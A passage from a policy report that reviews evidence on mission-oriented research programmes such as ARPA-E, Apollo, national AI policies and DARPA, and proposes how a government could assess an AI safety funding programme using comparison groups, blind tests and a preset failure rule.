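One option is to compare a programme's grants with those from another agency. Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti did this in a 2018 paper, using nearly 4,000 awards that the US Department of Energy made between 2009 and 2015. The odds of producing both a scientific paper and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E's awards as for similar awards from the rest of the department. If 2 per cent of the other awards produced both, for example, at least 9 per cent of ARPA-E's would have.

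Producing both a paper and a patent from the same project is a good sign for ARPA-E, which is supposed to work between basic science and industry. But its directors look for teams that can do both kinds of work, and some of those teams would have produced both with other funding.

The 2017 National Academies review mainly assessed how ARPA-E operated. The committee had only six years of data, which it said did not support conclusions as firm as policymakers might want. It judged that ARPA-E had done well at attracting capable directors and giving them authority, and left the agency's long-term performance for later study.

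The closest thing to a long-run result is a 2020 study by Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger, Erin Baker and Laura Díaz Anadón, which followed 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. It compared them with companies that ARPA-E had rejected, start-ups funded by a related government programme, and other similar start-ups. The ARPA-E companies patented more than any of these groups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups.

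If the study had compared the funded companies only with rejected applicants, ARPA-E would have looked like a commercial success. Some of the rejected companies may have been weaker from the start, so it helps to have more than one comparison group. With only 25 funded companies, the study could also have missed a moderate commercial benefit. There is therefore fairly good evidence that ARPA-E helps companies invent things, but only weak evidence that it helps them succeed in the market.

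### What the Moon landing did for the economy

Supporters of missions often claim that these programmes make the whole economy more productive. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) tested this claim on the American space programme, which cost more than 0.7 per cent of US GDP in the mid-1960s and employed over 400,000 people at its peak.

They couldn't simply check whether places with NASA contracts grew faster, because NASA may have picked industries that were already growing. They used the Soviet Union to get round the problem:

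1. They read declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme and listed the technologies it needed.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to find out which industries in which counties already specialised in them.
3. They compared the growth of those local industries with that of others, before and after the space race began, using data from 1947 to 1992.

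A list of Soviet needs could not reflect lobbying by an American company or its member of Congress. The two groups of industries had also grown at about the same rate before the space race, so the later difference was probably due to NASA's money.

The specialised industries did grow more. Each dollar that NASA spent on contractors raised manufacturing output, minus the cost of materials, by about $1.60. But other research had found similar effects for ordinary government spending, with estimates of up to $2. Kantor and Whalley also found no sign that neighbouring firms had become more productive by learning from the contractors.

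The study could have missed some benefits because it covers only manufacturing and only NASA's contractors. It leaves out NASA's own laboratories, university research, anything that foreign companies learned, and benefits such as better weather forecasts. Even so, the results seem to have made Kantor and Whalley more cautious over time. They described the economic effects as "meaningful" in their 2023 abstract but as "only modest" in the published version (Kantor and Whalley, 2025). Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits had been real but the economic ones were narrower than people often assume.

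Apollo still achieved its goal, which was to land a person on the Moon. The lesson for a minister is to judge a mission by its own goal and not to promise growth as well. If a programme the size of Apollo had no detectable effect on neighbouring firms, an assessor is unlikely to detect the effect of a £60 million safety programme on national productivity.

### AI policies in 42 countries

A government without a comparison group often looks at researchers or companies before and after it supported them. This can mislead in AI because almost everything in the field has been growing.

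*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity* (Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, working paper, about 2025) shows how misleading the simple method can be. It covers inventors in 42 countries, including China and the United States, and about 1.6 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. It compares the change among inventors after their country's first national AI policy with the change among inventors in countries that did not yet have one. The paper gives the number of policies as 120 in one place and 188 in another.

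The effect they were looking for can be written as:

Effect = (A₁ / A₀) / (B₁ / B₀) − 1

A₀ and A₁ are the average output of inventors before and after the policy in countries that adopted one, and B₀ and B₁ are the same figures for the comparison countries. In an invented example, output rises from 100 to 140 patents in the first group and from 100 to 154 in the second. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would show a gain of 40 per cent, but the formula gives a loss of 9 per cent because output grew more in the comparison countries.

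Liu and colleagues found a relative loss of about that size, and the table gives their main results.

| Measure, per inventor | Change relative to countries without a policy |
|---|---|
| Number of AI patent applications | Down 9% |
| Average number of times later patents cited them | Down 30% |
| Applications weighted by those citations | Down 37.5% |
| Number of novel applications | Up 3.4% |
| Novel applications as a share of the total | Up 2.8 percentage points |

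An application counted as novel if a text comparison found no very similar one from the same year. Novel patents were about 30 per cent more likely than others to receive no citations, but nearly twice as likely to be among the most-cited 0.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies moved inventors towards riskier work, which lowers output at first and may raise it later. They argue that if the money had just made inventors lazy, inventors would have filed more safe, routine patents, and novelty would have fallen. They also checked patents outside AI and found much smaller changes, which could easily have been due to chance. This makes it less likely that the countries with AI policies were becoming less inventive in general.

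The evidence for a later recovery is weaker. Eight years after the first policy, inventors were producing more patents in the top 1 per cent than the comparison group, although their total output was still lower. But the patent data ends in 2019, so the eight-year figure covers only countries that introduced their first policy by 2011. These include the United States, where the recovery may have more to do with AI companies than with the policy.

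An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, put more weight on another explanation, that governments are bad at identifying the most promising projects. Both explanations predict a fall in output. If inventors are taking more risks, the government should be patient, but if officials are choosing badly, it should change how they choose projects.

Some American data supports each of them. Between 2011 and 2019, AI patents with US government funding were more likely to be novel than other AI patents. They were less likely to go uncited, but also less likely to reach the top 1 per cent. Officials seem to have been better at avoiding the worst projects than at finding the best. Liu and colleagues take the shortage of breakthroughs as a sign that the government funded work the private sector would have refused. That is possible, but private investors might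 have refused it because it was mediocre.

The results also varied with the type of policy. Support for public researchers was associated with fewer but more novel patents, and support for small firms with more but less novel ones. Ethical guidance and regulation, which were most common in Europe, were associated with declines in both the number and novelty of patents. The average over 42 countries therefore combines policies with very different results. Many of these policies were broad strategies that offered scholarships or computing power but had no staff to choose and stop projects. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, because a team that publishes a good test for deception has no reason to patent it.

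### The case against missions

People who argue for missions usually point to Apollo or the internet. In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, the introduction to a book of critical essays, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023) object that the failures have been forgotten. In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the one that had put a man on the Moon. The campaign fell far short of its aims, and in 2016 President Obama began another, called the Cancer Moonshot.

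Henrekson and colleagues also quote the economist Josh Lerner, who wrote that for every effective government intervention there had been dozens or even hundreds of failures. Lerner's ratio sounds more like a judgement than a count, but it points to a real problem, which is that researchers seldom study failed programmes. Suppose that 20 governments each run the programme of 30 projects described above. On average, about nine will have at least one breakthrough. People will write books about the directors of those nine and find that they were bold and independent, but the other 11 may have been too.

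Another objection is that officials are badly placed to choose projects, because they may never find out that they backed the wrong one, whereas a company that backs the wrong product loses customers. Henrekson and colleagues would prefer governments to set fair rules and let many entrepreneurs experiment, so that competition can sort out the good ideas. They also cite the economist Richard Nelson and his co-authors, who argued in 2012 that Apollo is the wrong model for today's social problems. Apollo had a definite technical goal and ended when NASA reached it. The objection is therefore strong against a programme to "make AI safe" but weak against one with a definite technical goal, such as testing whether agents resist hidden instructions.

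The argument for preferring markets is less convincing for AI safety than for most technologies, because customers do not bear all the harm from an unsafe model.

Critics also fear that established companies will capture the money, and large programmes give them a reason to try. Henrekson and colleagues report that the European Union's Green Deal was to spend €1,000 billion over ten years, more than 40 per cent of it on hydrogen technologies.

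A little evidence on capture comes from DARPA. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), a preliminary paper, found that organisations where a programme manager had previously worked or studied received an average of $16–20 million each, compared with $3–5 million for the others. The connected organisations also produced more patents and citations within three years, which suggests that managers knew which teams were good and were not just helping their friends. But a team with more money can be expected to patent more, and the paper also found that a few large recipients got much of the funding.

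Robert Atkinson, the president of the think tank ITIF, has a different complaint. Atkinson, in *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, argues that missions divert innovation policy from economic growth and competition with China towards social goals, while their supporters promise both. He would ask three questions about any proposed mission:

1. Is the problem worth the money, given everything else the government could fund?
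2. Is innovation policy the best way to solve it, or would regulation or direct investment work better?
3. Will the mission really bring the economic benefits that its supporters claim?

Atkinson likes the idea of some missions, such as one for house-building, which could make homes cheaper and create competitive firms. His essay has no data of its own, and much of it is an attack on Mazzucato's politics. But his second question is a good one for AI safety, where a rule might sometimes achieve more than a research grant. His third question is easy to answer if the minister has promised only safety.

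### What the defenders say

The public argument has been bad-tempered. Henrekson and colleagues, themselves critics of missions, report that in 2022 Mazzucato dismissed an earlier book of criticism as an attack on "a strawman" and said a longer reply would follow. They say that she did not answer when someone asked about the reply four months later, and that her colleague Rainer Kattel called the book "intellectually embarrassing". Defenders of missions have better arguments than these.

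Supporters of mission programmes make three arguments. One is that a programme should be judged as a whole. Venture capitalists expect most of their companies to fail, and those failures don't prove that they choose badly. Another is that some problems are too large for anyone but governments. Mazzucato has written that only governments can pay for the transition away from fossil fuels on the scale required and coordinate everyone involved. The third is that missions need more time before anyone can judge them fairly.

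The first and last replies are weak because an agency can use them indefinitely. If every failure is explained as a result of ambitious goals and every missing result as still to come, no evidence could count against the programme. A director who wants credit for success has to state in advance what would count as failure.

Better evidence could settle some of the dispute:

| Claim | How to test it | Evidence so far |
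|---|---|---|
| People pick the famous successes after the event | List every programme, with the goal and date it had at the start | Very little, because agencies seldom open their records |
| Officials choose projects badly | Follow the proposals they rejected as well as those they funded | Mixed: ARPA-E's low-scoring choices did about as well as its others, but Goldstein and Kearney could not follow the rejected ones |
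| Insiders capture the money | Compare the results of connected and unconnected recipients | One preliminary study of DARPA, which found that connected recipients did better |
| Missions raise growth more than other spending | Compare similar industries with and without the money | Kantor and Whalley found no such advantage for the space programme in manufacturing |
| Governments should steer research towards social goals | Evidence can show the cost, but people also disagree about what matters | Not something a study can settle |

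Access to records is the main obstacle in the first row. At the time of writing, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever been allowed into DARPA's archives, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, for their history of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Researchers know more about ARPA-E than about the much older DARPA, largely because ARPA-E shared its project data. A new agency could promise from its first day to share its project data with researchers.

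### Who will assess ARIA and AISI

ARIA is responsible for evaluating the impact of its own programmes, and its performance will be formally reviewed after ten years of operations, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The answer cites the agency's founding agreement with the government, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), so the review should come in about 2033.

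Ten years is a sensible period for an agency that wants breakthroughs, and it protects directors from ministers who want results before the next election. But Safeguarded AI is due to finish in 2027. By 2033 its staff and teams will have moved on, and a reviewer will struggle to find out what AI companies would have done without the programme.

In its corporate plan, ARIA (2025) says that its success "will be measured by the lives transformed" by its work. This aim is admirable but very difficult to measure. If verified software prevents an attack on a water company, the company's customers will never know that ARIA helped them. Parliament also receives ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), printed in July 2026. Accounts help MPs check how an agency spent its money, but someone still has to test whether the research worked.

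AISI could ask an outside researcher to follow both the 60 teams it funded through the Alignment Project and the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected, an option ARIA doesn't have. This would cost very little compared with the grants. AISI should start soon, while the rejected teams still remember what they planned to do.

### An assessment plan for a safety programme

Assessment of a safety programme has to begin before the programme does. Suppose a government plans to fund 30 safety projects at £2 million each. It could set aside 3 per cent of the budget, or £1.8 million, for an evaluator who reports to Parliament rather than the programme's director. Before the first payment, the evaluator would test the best existing methods and store every applicant's score.

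| Time after the start | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Whether teams have hired people and met their first milestones, and whether the director has changed or stopped weak projects | The original plan |
| Three years | Whether each team's method beats the best alternative on hidden tests, and whether another team can reproduce the result | The best method that anyone can use without the programme, and the work of narrowly rejected applicants |
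| Five years | Whether developers or independent testers use the method, and whether it still works on the latest models | Methods that companies developed themselves, and the later work of the rejected applicants |

The one-year check can show that a programme is in trouble but not that it is succeeding. Most of the useful evidence on quality comes at three years. The last check is needed because a method that works on today's models may be useless on models built five years later, and because a method provides no protection unless people use it.

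#### The comparison group

Narrowly rejected applicants were the comparison group in the study of the US Air Force's awards, and they would suit a safety programme too. They are harder to identify when a panel relies on discussion, as the Alignment Project's did, because it may be unclear which rejected proposals came closest to winning. The panel should therefore score every shortlisted proposal, even if the director can overrule the scores.

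A fairer method is to draw lots among the proposals near the funding cutoff. If the panel can fund ten more projects and has 20 proposals that it can't rank with confidence, a lottery will lower the quality of the funded projects very little, if at all. Any later difference between the funded and unfunded groups will then come from the money or from chance. Some applicants will dislike the lottery, but they may prefer it to being rejected over a tenth of a point.

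The main limitation is the small number of projects. Suppose that 40 per cent of 60 funded teams and 20 per cent of 41 rejected teams produce a method that someone else uses. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 17 points, so the evaluator could just about conclude that the funding helped. A 10-point difference would be too small to support that conclusion. A programme of 30 projects would need an even larger difference to show a clear effect, so funders should use the same measures in every round and combine the results.

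Rejected applicants have little reason to fill in a questionnaire. The call for proposals should state that applicants agree to follow-up, and the evaluator can pay them for their time or use public records of their papers, software and jobs. Some rejected teams will find money elsewhere and do the work anyway. The evaluator should keep them in the comparison, because they show what would have happened without the programme.

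Unfunded teams will use the methods that funded teams publish, which will make the two groups look more alike and the programme look less effective than it was. The evaluator can reduce this problem by recording which team developed each method first and who adopted it later.

#### The tests

The evaluator should test methods without knowing who produced them. She could receive methods from funded teams, rejected teams and companies, labelled only with code numbers, and attack each for the same length of time. The hidden tests and measures of general capability would be of the same kind the director uses to manage the projects, but with new examples no team has seen. The evaluator should publish the results, whatever they are, on a date fixed at the start.

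A researcher developing a theory of how to supervise very capable systems may have nothing to test after three years. For such projects, the evaluator could ask several experts from outside the field's usual circle to read work by funded and rejected teams with the names removed. Their opinions would be less reliable than a test, so the evaluator should report them separately from test results.

#### A rule for calling it a failure

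Judging a programme a failure because it produced no breakthrough is a bad rule, since the good programme described earlier would produce none 55 per cent of the time. It is much better to count a more common kind of success. Suppose each project has a 30 per cent chance of beating the best alternative on the hidden tests after three years in a good programme, and a 10 per cent chance in a poor one. The good programme would then average nine successes and the poor one three.

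The government could announce in advance that it will call the programme a failure if fewer than six of the 30 projects succeed. With these invented chances, the government would wrongly fail a good programme about 8 per cent of the time and wrongly pass a poor one about 7 per cent of the time. These errors would be more frequent if all the projects depended on one idea, so a director who relies on a single idea also needs a test of it.

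Teams might pass the tests with methods that have no practical use. Under the rule, the programme should therefore also fail if, after five years, nobody outside it uses any of its methods without being paid to. If the director changes the goal halfway through, as happened at ARIA, the evaluator should report the result against both the old goal and the new one, so that readers can see that the first goal was missed, even if the change was wise.

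Calling a programme a failure doesn't have to end anyone's career. In an essay summarised by the Good Science Project, Adam Russell argues for "intelligible failure" and asks how any ARPA can know whether its assumptions are valid. If the evaluator finds that 28 of the 30 methods stop working on a larger model, the next director will know what to test first. Without that finding, she may spend another £60 million learning that the methods don't work at that scale.
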